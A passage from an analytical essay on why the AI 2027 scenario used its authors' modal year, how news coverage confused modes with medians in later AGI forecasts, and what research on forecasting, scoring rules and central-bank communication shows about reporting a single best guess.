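In the October 2025 discussion, Lifland called the process "some mixture" of choosing what felt most likely at each point and making sure the whole story felt plausible. The team mostly didn't calculate probabilities. Lifland told AXRP that the team never worked out in much detail what they were optimizing for.

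Lifland's version fits the other evidence better, since someone writing strictly step by step would not have needed war games or decided in advance that some inventions would arrive. Neither account gives a reason to think that *AI 2027* is the most likely complete scenario, because nobody compared its probability with that of any other. Kokotajlo told Sun that this exact scenario is extremely unlikely.

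### Did the steps produce the year?

Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to reconstruct how their research had shaped the scenario. As far as they could remember, the median that set the year came partly from a very crude version of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument. The timelines model they published with the scenario came later and mostly served as a check. If it had convinced them that 2027 was implausible, they would have rewritten the story.

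Other parts of the research had more influence. The team finished its forecast of computing power early and copied it straight into the scenario. It used its takeoff model to help decide which milestones to include and how far apart to put them, but neither author could remember whether the model had changed the overall speed.

A graph that the team published with the scenario also suggests that they chose the year first. It showed the length of the tasks AI could complete, with each doubling taking 15% less time than the one before. Lifland said the team had set this percentage so that the superhuman coder would arrive at roughly the right time for the story. The curve didn't come from the timelines model, and was barely within the range of the model's simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. Lifland called it a mistake not to have used a real simulation. A reader objected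 that the mathematics might make the scenario more credible while having little to do with the actual decisions.

This weakens the charge that the step-by-step method made the scenario too fast. If the authors chose the year first, they didn't get it by adding up the most likely lengths of the steps. The story differs from Kokotajlo's median at publication by about a year because he changed his mind in February 2025, and it differs more from Lifland's median because the authors decided to follow Kokotajlo.

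Kokotajlo's original median may have been too early for the reason the critics gave. In Lifland's retelling, the argument for 2027 involved one missing ability and one way to supply it, and didn't mention wars, regulation or other delays. But Kokotajlo may have allowed for delays intuitively, and the retelling is too short to show whether he did. Max Harms's complaint that the story is unrealistically smooth doesn't depend on where the year came from. The team could have chosen a good median and still included too few surprises in the years before it.

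### Objections to the title

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why the team had chosen 2027 when Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The commenter thought 2029 or 2030 would have made more sense and said that choosing the most likely year felt "a bit disingenuous". The commenter added that if 2027 passed without AGI, many people would decide that the authors had always been wrong and might miss the point of the scenario.

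Lifland replied that using the mode was fine as long as it wasn't too far from the middle of the distribution and the authors were open about it. Lifland conceded that pushing for a date between the authors' views would probably have been reasonable, but hadn't really considered this at the time. Another participant argued that it can be prudent to warn people about a significant risk that could arrive much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. Lifland may have given this some weight, but said that the team hadn't explicitly considered how well the title would spread.

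"Disingenuous" seems too harsh, because the team chose 2027 when it was Kokotajlo's median and kept it mainly to avoid rewriting a nearly finished draft. They also disclosed the difference from the start, though far more people see a title than a footnote. Harms wrote soon after publication that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and wished the team had warned of this more visibly.

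In November 2025 the team moved the explanation to the introduction, with a note saying that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". Even people who followed the project closely had been confusing the mode with the median. A month earlier, a commenter on LessWrong had written that the team always described the scenario as faster than their mode, and Lifland explained that they meant their median.

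Sun raised the related worry that a long series of definite events creates an illusion of certainty. Kokotajlo shared the worry and said the answer was many scenarios, like the branches of a tree. The team had made a start by writing two endings. It also held a contest for other people's scenarios, but received only about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality. The two endings show that the team was unsure how things would turn out, but they don't help explain the year in the title. The story divides only after AI has automated its own research, so both endings depict the same year.

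### What the newspapers compared

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that AI progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and gave a new forecast of "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The team released a new forecasting model the next month. Several newspapers then reported that the authors had delayed their prediction. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

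In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a list of errors in these articles. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old modal year with the arrival date the new model gives when its parameters are set to their medians. The Washington Post had also compared the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new medians. Neither comparison measures how far anyone had changed their mind, because a mode and a median can differ within a single forecast. Kokotajlo's median was already about a year later than his mode on the day "AI 2027" was published.

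The same four newspapers also attributed Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo. The model's website used Lifland's parameters by default, and Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did. The website explained this, but the project has since made Kokotajlo's parameters the default. The project also accepted that the mistake about modes and medians was "tricky" to avoid, because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

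Even with the right person and the right statistic, the model's output differed from the author's forecast. In January 2026, Lifland expected coding to be automated about 1.5 years later than the model predicted, but AGI to arrive about 1.5 years earlier.

A fair comparison uses the same person, milestone and statistic. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030. The project treats a year without a month as the middle of that year, which makes the change about two years and five months. The change was closer to three years if the old median was at the start of 2028, and closer to two if it was at the end.

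| What is compared | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 | About 1 year |
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Old mode with new median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3.5 years |

The new mode, which is the peak Toby Ord described in Kokotajlo's distribution, had moved much less than the median. Comparing the old mode with the new median therefore gives a longer delay than comparing the two modes or the two medians.

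The error persisted until at least October, when Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 at the start of the year. His median was 2028 when "AI 2027" was published and December 2030 in January 2026, so the reported delay of seven years was nearly three times the real one. The 2034 figure may have come from the model's website, since it is closer to Lifland's median than to Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's forecasts had been getting earlier for months when the article appeared.

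### Back towards 2027

The first of these changes came in April, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both authors' medians for AGI about 1.5 years earlier, Kokotajlo's to roughly the middle of 2029 and Lifland's to the middle of 2033. Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone, the automated coder, moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The length of the coding tasks that AI could complete was growing faster than the authors had expected, and Kokotajlo had been impressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

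The authors also used the scenario to measure progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they had predicted were growing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff the scenario puts in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Kokotajlo treated stretching the scenario to fit the observed pace as one more forecasting method, and was encouraged that its result roughly agreed with the others. But the year in the scenario was Kokotajlo's own median from 2024, so this method mostly updates an old opinion. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if the year had come from somewhere else.

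Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published new forecasts for the automated coder in August.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters almost agreed about how soon the milestone could come, with 10th percentiles within five months of each other. They disagreed mainly about how late it could come, with 90th percentiles up to forty years apart. A story set in 2027 could therefore seem plausible to all of them even though their medians were more than two years apart. On the Lawfare podcast that month, Kokotajlo called 2030 a fairly long timeline for superintelligence, though it was the median for Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with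 him.

The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The authors admitted that they hadn't made this clear before, and that some of them had already been assuming it while their published material implied the opposite. Part of the change since January could therefore be because they were answering a slightly different question.

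A larger revision followed on November 10, 2026. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November.

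The update reports that all its authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. A company would rather rely entirely on such a system than employ the best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of such a system arriving before 2029.

The 35% to 65% chance of AGI before 2028 comes from the same update. Judging by the distribution that Ord described, Kokotajlo gave this a chance of between 10% and 27% in early 2026. If the new range reflects differences between the authors, and Kokotajlo still has the earliest forecast among them, 2027 is probably Kokotajlo's median again.

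Others think the authors have gone too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, summed up the 35% to 65% range as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027. That summary turns roughly even odds into a definite forecast, much as the newspapers had done, although the authors had invited this with a title saying that the intelligence explosion looked set to happen in 2027 "after all".

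Tadepalli's main objection doesn't depend on that reading. METR's report is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. But people who expect AGI to take much longer usually doubt the next step, from automated research to AI that can do everything else. That step may require data from other fields that is slow to collect, and METR's findings don't show how long the step would take.

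## What do people report when asked for a best guess?

Newspapers misread the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, although they could have looked up which statistic each one was. Most forecasts don't specify the statistic. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, for example, regularly asks Americans, "What do you believe your annual earnings will be in four months?" In *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019) point out that someone could reasonably answer with a mean, a median or a mode. Much of the evidence points to the mode, although economists usually assume that the answer is a mean.

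### Guessing with known odds

The simplest way to find out which statistic people give is to have them predict numbers from a distribution the researchers control. Peterson and Miller did this in 1964, using rewards that made the mode, median or mean the best answer. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, participants could predict the mode and median accurately when the rewards favored them, but had difficulty with the mean. This is plausible, because the mean takes the most calculation.

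Survey questions rarely come with such rewards, so Kröger and Pierrot (2019), in *What point of a distribution summarises point predictions?*, simply asked laboratory participants for their best guess of the next random draw. The participants knew the distributions, which varied in where the mode, median and mean fell. Most gave a number close to one of these three points, usually the mode.

Participants also seemed to think in terms of values, such as the most likely number, rather than percentiles. Almost 60% of the forecasts were based on a value such as the mean or the mode, and only 5% on a percentile. The median is the 50th percentile, so few people seem to make a best guess by looking for the point that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. A reader who assumes that an unlabelled date is a median will probably be wrong more often than right.

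The wording of the question makes some difference. In *Comparison of different question formats eliciting point predictions* (Kröger and Pierrot, 2019), participants had to give one of four things:

- a guess of the next draw
- a single guess as close as possible to the next six draws
- the mean of the next six draws
- the median of the next six draws

Most answers were close to the mode, both when people guessed the next draw and when they gave one guess for six draws, though the mean and the median were more common in the second case. When the question named the mean or the median, people moved their answers towards it, and those who were better with numbers or had more experience did so more precisely. But skill with numbers did not explain people's guesses of the next draw, so reporting the mode is not just a mistake by people who are bad at arithmetic.

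The mode is a sensible bet on a single draw, and a forecaster might choose it for the same reason, since a technology first arrives only once. But the participants in these experiments knew the distribution before they guessed, while someone asked when AI will outperform human experts has no distribution to look at and may give a year without forming one.

### Economists compared with their own probabilities

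The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter, asks economists for a single figure for US growth and another for inflation. It also asks them for the probability that growth and inflation will each fall within various ranges. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) compares each economist's single figures with their probabilities.

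The probabilities only set limits on the mean. Clements (2025), in *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited*, gives an example with a 50% chance of a figure between 2 and 3, a 30% chance of 3 to 4, and a 20% chance of 4 to 5. The mean is 2.7 if all the probability is at the bottom of each range and 3.7 if it is all at the top. The median is between 2 and 3, and so is the mode if it lies in the most likely range. A forecast of 2.8 could therefore be the mean, median or mode, while 2.2 could only be the median or mode, and 3.4 could only be the mean.

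Engelberg and colleagues found that most of the economists' forecasts were close to the centre of their own distributions. As Dimitriadis and colleagues note, most were within the limits for the mean, median and mode alike, so we often can't tell from this method which one an economist had in mind. The forecasts that differed from the centre tended to be more favourable about the economy than the same person's probabilities implied.

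Clements repeated the comparison with 154 quarterly surveys from 1981 to 2019. The table shows the share of forecasts within the limits for each statistic.

| Forecast | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, about one quarter ahead | 92.6% | 91.6% | 91.8% |
| Growth, about two years ahead | 76.9% | 80.6% | 87.1% |
| Inflation, about one quarter ahead | 87.0% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Inflation, about two years ahead | 78.9% | 78.7% | 80.3% |

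The three statistics do about equally well one quarter ahead, when little uncertainty is left to separate them. Two years ahead, the mode does best, clearly so for growth.

Clements concentrates on the mean, as most economists do, and finds the same optimism. Two years ahead, 18.4% of the growth forecasts were too high to be the mean and only 4.7% were too low. But this imbalance nearly disappears if the forecasts are modes, with 6.7% too high and 6.2% too low. If economists think a deep recession is more likely than an equally large boom, their distributions have a long tail of low growth, which puts the mode above the mean. An economist who reports the mode will then look optimistic to anyone who expects the mean.

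The choice of statistic doesn't explain why inflation forecasts were more often too low than too high. Of the forecasts made two years ahead, 16.0% were too low to be the mean and 5.2% were too high, while 13.2% were too low to be the mode and 6.4% were too high.

When an economist's figure and probabilities disagree, the probabilities are usually less accurate. Clements found no evidence that the disagreements arise because economists update their probabilities less often than their figures. Assigning probabilities may simply be hard. Disagreements about inflation were roughly twice as common after 2014, when the survey used ranges half a percentage point wide, as before 1992, when the ranges were two points wide. Part of this increase must come from the method, because narrower ranges also set narrower limits on the mean implied by the probabilities. An earlier paper, *Probability distributions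 or point predictions?* (2014), argued that surveys should keep asking for a single figure as well as for probabilities, which seems right given how unreliable the probabilities can be.

Zhao (2023), in *Internal consistency of household inflation expectations*, similarly found that most households in a New York Fed survey gave an inflation figure close to the centre of their own distribution. People with more income, education and financial literacy were more consistent. Dimitriadis and colleagues report that the mode matched the households' figures best, but the mean and median were also possible for a majority of households.

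### Judging forecasts by what happened

Researchers can also compare people's forecasts with the outcomes, without using their probabilities. Dimitriadis and colleagues did this with the New York Fed's earnings question, using 3,916 forecasts that 2,628 people made between 2015 and 2018 and the earnings they reported four months after each forecast.

The test is whether the forecasts are rational, meaning that they make full use of what the forecaster knew at the time. If people report means, their errors should average zero. If they report medians, the outcome should be above the forecast as often as below it. If they report modes, errors should be most concentrated around zero, so small errors should be about equally common on either side. None of these patterns should depend on anything the forecaster already knew. For example, if people who forecast high earnings on average earn less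 than they predicted, their forecasts are not rational means.

The mean failed even the basic test. If the forecasts had been rational means, the chance of an average error so far from zero would have been less than 1%. The median passed this test but clearly failed once the researchers accounted for how high each person's forecast was. The mode passed every version of the test, including those that accounted for people's previous income, type of employer and recent job offers. Dimitriadis and colleagues concluded that people, taken as a whole, were reporting the outcome they thought most likely.

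However, passing is weaker evidence for the mode than it would be for the mean or the median, because the test for the mode relies mostly on forecasts with small errors and so uses less of the data. Halving the test's random noise takes about eleven times as many forecasts for the mode, compared with four times as many for the mean or the median. With the same amount of data, the test is therefore more likely to miss a fault in forecasts of the mode.

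The test can also fail to tell the three statistics apart. If people's distributions are symmetric with a single peak, no amount of data will show which statistic they meant, because all three coincide. If the distributions are slightly skewed, the three numbers are so close that separating them would take a very large sample.

Even strong skew may not be enough to show which statistic people report. Suppose everyone's distribution has the same shape, differing only in its centre and width, and the median is always a third of the way from the mean to the mode. Someone who reports the median then gives exactly the same answers as someone who averages the mean and the mode, giving the mean twice the weight.

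This problem may explain why the results differed by income. For people with low incomes, only the mode and statistics very close to it fitted the forecasts, but for people with middle and high incomes, the mean fitted as well. Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest that all three groups may have reported the mode, but only the low earners faced prospects skewed enough to show it. Among people under 40 with low incomes, no statistic fitted, so at least some of them must have made poor forecasts, whichever statistic they had in mind.

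Professional institutions don't all report the same statistic either. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite earlier research which found that central banks' published inflation forecasts are almost always modes. But when they tested growth forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff, the forecasts were consistent with the mean and not with the median or mode. They think this is because the staff use statistical models, which are nearly always built to predict means. Forecasts of AI that come from a model could differ in the same way from those based on a person's judgement.

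### Forecasts made by imagining the work

Predicting when a task will be finished is the closest everyday equivalent of forecasting an arrival date. Researchers have repeatedly found that people expect to finish earlier than they do. *Backward planning* lists studies of personal, academic and work-related tasks, and describes the planning fallacy as underestimating how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks took longer in the past.

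In the first of five studies in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students in their last semester of work on a thesis. They asked each student to predict as accurately as possible when they would finish it. They also asked for the finish dates if everything went as well, or as poorly, as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

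| Prediction | Average days from the call | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 49% |
| Actual time taken | 55.5 | |

The actual average leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true delay was even longer. The predictions were informative, since students who expected to take longer usually did (a correlation of 0.77). But the best estimates were only about six days later than the dates students predicted if everything went perfectly.

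Buehler and colleagues thought people make these predictions by telling themselves a story about how they will do the work. When they asked students to think aloud while predicting, the students talked mainly about their plans. Predicting this way is much like writing a scenario, and past delays have little influence on the predicted date.

People may not think of the past at all, or may not know which past tasks are similar enough to count. They may also dismiss past delays as exceptions. Buehler and colleagues give the example of an academic who blames an unproductive weekend on visiting in-laws, and so expects to get everything done on a weekend when they are away. In two of the studies, people attributed earlier failures to outside, temporary or one-off causes. Each explanation may be true, but the next task will probably have a one-off problem of its own.

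When the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the prediction, the bias disappeared. *Planning Fallacy*, a post on an online forum, likewise recommends asking how long similar projects have taken while ignoring whatever seems special about the current one, or asking an experienced outsider. The post states without qualification that the answer will be true. But in the last of the five studies, people who predicted when someone else would finish guessed too late, so an outsider's date can also need correcting.

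### Reporting the mode or being biased

Someone whose predictions are usually too early may have an accurate distribution with a long late tail and report its mode, or their whole distribution may be too early.

Suppose a type of task takes a median of 10 months, with the lognormal spread used earlier (a σ of 0.8). One planner knows this and reports the mode, which is about 5.3 months. Another believes the median is 5.3 months, with the same spread, and reports the median. They give the same best guess, but their answers to other questions differ.

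| | Accurate distribution, reports the mode | Distribution too early, reports the median |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 5.3 months | 5.3 months |
| Tasks finished by then | 21% | 21% |
| Date with even odds, if asked | 10 months | 5.3 months |
| Tasks finished by then | 50% | 21% |
| 90th percentile, if asked | 27.9 months | 14.7 months |
| Tasks finished by then | 90% | 68% |

A researcher needs several percentiles from each planner, and the outcomes of many tasks, to tell the planners apart. An accurate planner will finish about half of the tasks by their median dates and about 90% by their 90th-percentile dates. Best guesses and outcomes alone can't distinguish the planners, however many the researcher collects. A planner can also have both problems and report the mode of a distribution that is already too early.

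The students' best estimates, taken alone, could have come from people with no bias. If a forecaster's completion times are lognormal and 30% of tasks are finished by the mode, σ is about 0.53 and the average task takes about 1.5 times as long as the mode. For a mode of 33.9 days, that gives an average of 52 days, close to the 55.5 days the students took.

The students' dates for everything going as poorly as possible count against this explanation. The same lognormal gives a 56% chance of finishing within 48.6 days, so the students' worst case would be only slightly later than the median. If they had meant only a moderately bad case, with a 75% chance of finishing by then, about 28 of the 37 should have finished by that date, but 18 did. The chance of so few is about 1 in 2,000 if the students' delays were independent. Their distributions must have been too early, or at least have put far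 too little probability on long delays.

The predictions about other people also suggest a real bias, because they were too late. Someone who has an accurate, right-skewed distribution and reports its mode should give dates that are too early, whether the work is their own or someone else's. Outsiders' dates should be even earlier, because outsiders usually know less about the work, and more uncertainty around the same median makes the mode earlier.

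Deadlines could also test whether people report the mode. In a classroom survey, students told Buehler and colleagues that they finished about 73% of their projects on the day of the deadline. That makes the deadline by far the most likely finish date for such projects, so an unbiased student who reports the mode should name it. The researchers suspected that people instead expect to finish well before the deadline, in which case they are not reporting an accurate mode.

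Reporting the mode may explain more in other cases. Jørgensen's records of software work are consistent with developers reporting accurate modes. But the ranges that software professionals give are usually far too narrow, so developers could be right about the most likely effort and still badly underestimate how wrong they might be. The economists' growth forecasts also look like modes, but comparing them with the same economists' probabilities can't show whether those probabilities were accurate.

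Harms's comparison of *AI 2027* to the planning fallacy raises the same question. The forecasters' published percentiles show how far their modes were from their medians, but not whether the whole distributions were too early. The arrival of AGI will be only one outcome, which isn't enough to judge that.

A record of many smaller predictions would be more useful. The authors have begun one by grading the scenario's predictions for 2025, but these were single figures from a story. If the story used the most likely value each time, the slower pace they found could mean either that they expected too much or that they left out the less likely delays. To tell which, they would have needed to publish percentiles for each prediction too.

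## Which statistic suits which purpose?

People who ask for a best guess seldom explain how a wrong one would affect them. This matters because the mode, median and mean are each best under a different penalty for error. The table compares three possible single-date forecasts for the earlier lognormal waiting time, which has a median of 5 years and a σ of 0.8.

| Answer | Chance of being within six months | Average miss (years) | Average squared miss |
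|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, 2.6 years | 13.6% | 4.6 | 60.6 |
| Median, 5 years | 10.0% | 4.0 | 46.1 |
| Mean, 6.9 years | 6.7% | 4.3 | 42.5 |

If a forecast counts only if it is right or nearly right, the forecaster should name the date with the most probability close around it, which is the mode or very near it.

If the penalty is proportional to the error, the median is the best forecast. Moving the forecast one day later reduces the error by a day for every later arrival and increases it by a day for every earlier one, so the move lowers the expected penalty as long as more than half of the probability falls on later dates.

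If the penalty grows with the square of the miss, a ten-year miss carries a hundred times the penalty of a one-year miss. The few very late arrivals then count for much more, and the mean is the best forecast.

### When being late costs more than being early

Suppose a government has to be ready for the milestone, and each year of being unprepared does four times as much harm as each year of being ready too early, when staff and equipment stand idle. Postponing the ready date by a day saves a day of idleness if the milestone has not yet arrived, but adds a day of being unprepared if it has. If *p* is the chance that the milestone has arrived, the expected saving equals the expected added harm when 4*p* = 1 − *p*. This gives *p* = 20%, so the government should plan for the 20th percentile. In general, the right percentile is the harm from a year of being ready too early divided by the sum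 of that harm and the harm from a year of being unprepared.

In the example, the 20th percentile is just under 2.6 years. Planning to be ready by then gives an average loss of 5.2 units, compared with 7.1 for the median and 10.7 for the mean. Planning for the mode also gives 5.2, but only because the mode falls at the 21st percentile when σ is 0.8. If σ were 0.2, the mode would be the right date to plan for if being a year late were 1.4 times as bad as being a year early. If σ were 1.2, being late would have to be 7.7 times as bad. Someone who defends an early modal year as a prudent warning is arguing for a low percentile, which may be a quite different date.

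A low percentile also depends less than the median on the chance that the milestone never arrives. Raising that chance from zero to 30% moves the median from 5 years to 7.9, but moves the 20th percentile only from 2.6 years to 3.2.

The 20th percentile is right only if the harm from being unprepared builds up steadily. If being caught unprepared instead causes a single loss as large as that from 20 years of idle readiness, waiting another day is worthwhile only while the hazard is below one in twenty, or 5%, a year. In the example, the hazard passes 5% after about ten months, when there is only about a 1% chance that the milestone has arrived. A planner who fears one irreversible disaster should therefore be ready long before any date a forecaster would normally publish.

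### Why the forecaster needs to know the penalty

A scoring function is a rule that turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argued that whoever requests a forecast should either reveal the scoring function beforehand or ask for a particular statistic, such as the mean or a percentile, and use a scoring function that fits it.

To show what can go wrong, Gneiting simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset's daily value. One forecaster knew how the simulation worked and gave the true mean each day. An optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster easily had the lowest squared error, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist had the lowest relative error, which divides the miss by the forecast. A fourth forecaster, who had the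 same knowledge as the first but changed the answer to suit each scoring function, came first or tied for first on all of them.

Many businesses divide the miss by the actual outcome instead, which gives a percentage error. In three of the four surveys Gneiting collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents used this measure. This measure penalizes high forecasts more than low ones, since forecasting 10 when the outcome is 2 is an error of 400%, while forecasting 2 when the outcome is 10 is an error of 80%. Gneiting showed that the forecast that minimizes the expected percentage error is the median of an altered distribution, in which each outcome's probability is divided by the outcome and the results are rescaled.

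For a lognormal waiting time, this altered median equals the mode, so the best forecast in the example is 2.6 years. If the scorer divides by the forecast instead, the best forecast is 9.5 years. A forecaster with the same probabilities could therefore honestly give either date, or almost any date between them, depending on the scoring rule.

Even "only a hit counts" is ambiguous, because a hit can be defined in different ways. Gneiting cites a proposal by the statisticians Henderson, Jones and Stare to call a survival prediction accurate if the patient lives for between half and twice the predicted time. Under this rule, the median is the best answer in the example, with a 61% chance of being accurate, compared with 48% for the mode.

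### Why no scoring function fits the mode

The modal year, which is the year with the highest probability, is the best choice for a forecaster who must pick one calendar year from a fixed list and is penalized unless that year is right. In the seven-row table at the start, the modal year is year 1.

The same penalty does not work for an exact moment on a continuous scale, because the chance of naming that moment is zero and every answer does equally badly. Allowing some tolerance fixes this, but the best answer becomes the midpoint of the most probable window instead of the mode. In the example, that midpoint is 2.7 years with a tolerance of six months either way, and 3.3 years with a tolerance of two years either way.

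Gneiting didn't know whether another scoring function could make the mode itself the best answer. Heinrich (2014), in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, proved that none can when the quantity can take any value on a continuous scale and the forecaster's probability curve may have any shape. A statistic is elicitable if some scoring function makes it the only best answer for every distribution the forecaster might hold.

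The proof relied on curves with a very tall peak that contains almost no probability. In *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) doubted that such curves matter much in practice, so they proved the same result for continuous curves with only one peak. Most forecasts of arrival dates have this shape.

Their argument starts from curves that are almost flat. Suppose two forecasters both spread their probability almost evenly between year 2 and year 10, but one has a slight peak at year 3 and the other at year 8. The scoring function has to give each forecaster the lowest average penalty for answering with their own peak year. As the peaks shrink, both curves approach the same flat line, so the average penalties for the two answers must be equal there. The same is true of any two dates and any flat stretch that contains them. Heinrich-Mertsching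 and Fissler show that the penalty then can't depend on the answer at all, so it can't encourage anyone to give the mode.

The result doesn't rule out scoring functions for narrower groups of distributions. If every forecaster's curve were symmetric with a single peak, the absolute error would work, because the mode would equal the median. If every curve were lognormal, a forecaster could give two percentiles and anyone could calculate the mode from them. But *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2018) proved that no fixed number of ordinary statistics is enough to calculate the mode in general, even if every curve is a mixture of normal bell curves.

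The mode is also hard to estimate from samples. Dearborn and Frongillo describe a test by Heinrich, who took random samples from a curve with two peaks and looked for the narrow window containing the most points. For every window width, the window's midpoint was closer to the taller peak in at most 438 of 1,000 trials. Forecasters who estimate a modal date from simulated futures could also pick the wrong peak if the distribution has two peaks of similar height.

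Using calendar years avoids these problems but restricts how forecasts can be scored. According to Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, hit-or-miss scoring is essentially the only kind that works for the most likely category. It gives no credit for a near miss, so a forecaster who is one year out scores as badly as one who is fifty years out. A scorer who wants to reward near misses has to ask for a different statistic.

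### What central banks and fiscal forecasters publish

Economic institutions publish single figures for very uncertain quantities and have to decide what those figures represent. MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* describes how the Bank of England for years published the most likely path for growth and inflation, surrounded by a fan of probabilities. The Bank's August 2019 report also gave the mean and the median.

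In April 2024, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting. He wrote that the Bank's fan charts had "weak conceptual foundations" and received little public attention. City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform* reports that he wanted the Bank to eliminate the charts, put less emphasis on the central forecast and make more use of scenarios. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of his recommendations.

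The Bank has since adopted scenarios but still publishes fan charts and a central figure. Reuters (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Bank replaced its single forecast with three scenarios because of uncertainty caused by the Iran war. By November it had a central projection again, with two scenarios alongside. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for that month calls this projection "a reasonable baseline", and most of the Bank's rate-setting committee accepted that description. The phrase is a weaker claim than "most likely" and doesn't identify the figure as a mode, median or mean.

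The fans have also changed. They used to be skewed when the committee thought the risks were, but the Bank now bases them only on its past forecast errors, so readers have to use the scenarios to judge the direction of the risks. For the end of 2027, the central projection for inflation is 4.0%, compared with 5.5% in the adverse scenario and 3.6% in the scenario with weaker demand. The adverse scenario is much further from the central projection, but without probabilities for the scenarios, nobody can tell whether the median is above or below 4.0%.

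This could also make the forecasts harder to evaluate. The Bank of England has begun to examine its past errors in its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), as Bernanke also recommended. It can check a mean or a median against outcomes, but it has no such test for a "reasonable baseline".

Dropping the fan charts might have been a mistake anyway. *Uncertainty Communication*, a study of how to present forecasts, found that fan charts did best overall at conveying a distribution and that people found them easy to use. But the version with this result did not test scenarios, Bernanke's preferred alternative.

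The US Federal Reserve has long asked each of its policymakers for the "most likely outcomes" for growth, unemployment and inflation, and published the median of their answers. This is a median across people, but readers can easily mistake it for a value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. Suppose all the policymakers held the same skewed distribution for inflation, with a mode of 2% and a median of 2.5%. If they followed the instructions, they would all answer 2%, and that would be the published median, although each of them thought inflation would probably be higher. The median answer in a survey of AI experts has the same weakness if the experts report modes.

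The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's independent fiscal forecaster, aims for a median. Its *Do you take a deliberately cautious view in your forecasts* explains that the OBR has to judge whether the government has a better than 50% chance of meeting its fiscal targets, so it aims for forecasts where the outcome is equally likely to be higher or lower. Its *Using stochastic simulations to produce fan charts* explains that when the OBR runs simulations, it aligns their median with its central forecast.

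The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, calls its central forecast "the mid-point of a wide range of possible outcomes". In that forecast, the government meets its main target for 2029–30 with £15 billion to spare. Because the forecast is meant to be a median, this implies a better than even chance of success. If the forecast were a mode, it would not imply that when there was a long tail of bad outcomes.

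The OBR's fan charts, like the Bank's, reflect past forecast errors. They show a one-in-five chance of inflation above 4.5% in 2027 and a similar chance of inflation below 2.5%. The OBR warns in *PSNB fan charts* that such charts do not represent its view of specific risks. They show how uncertain someone should be if they believe, "rightly or wrongly", that past errors are a reasonable guide to future ones.

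Two forecasts can differ mainly because of their assumptions, even if they also report different statistics. The OBR expected inflation to peak at about 3.75% in early 2027, while the Bank expected about 5% by the middle of that year. The OBR used energy prices from August, and the Bank used prices from October, after a further rise. The Bank also expected higher energy prices to have a larger effect on wages. These assumptions probably explain most of the gap.

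### Choosing a statistic for an arrival date

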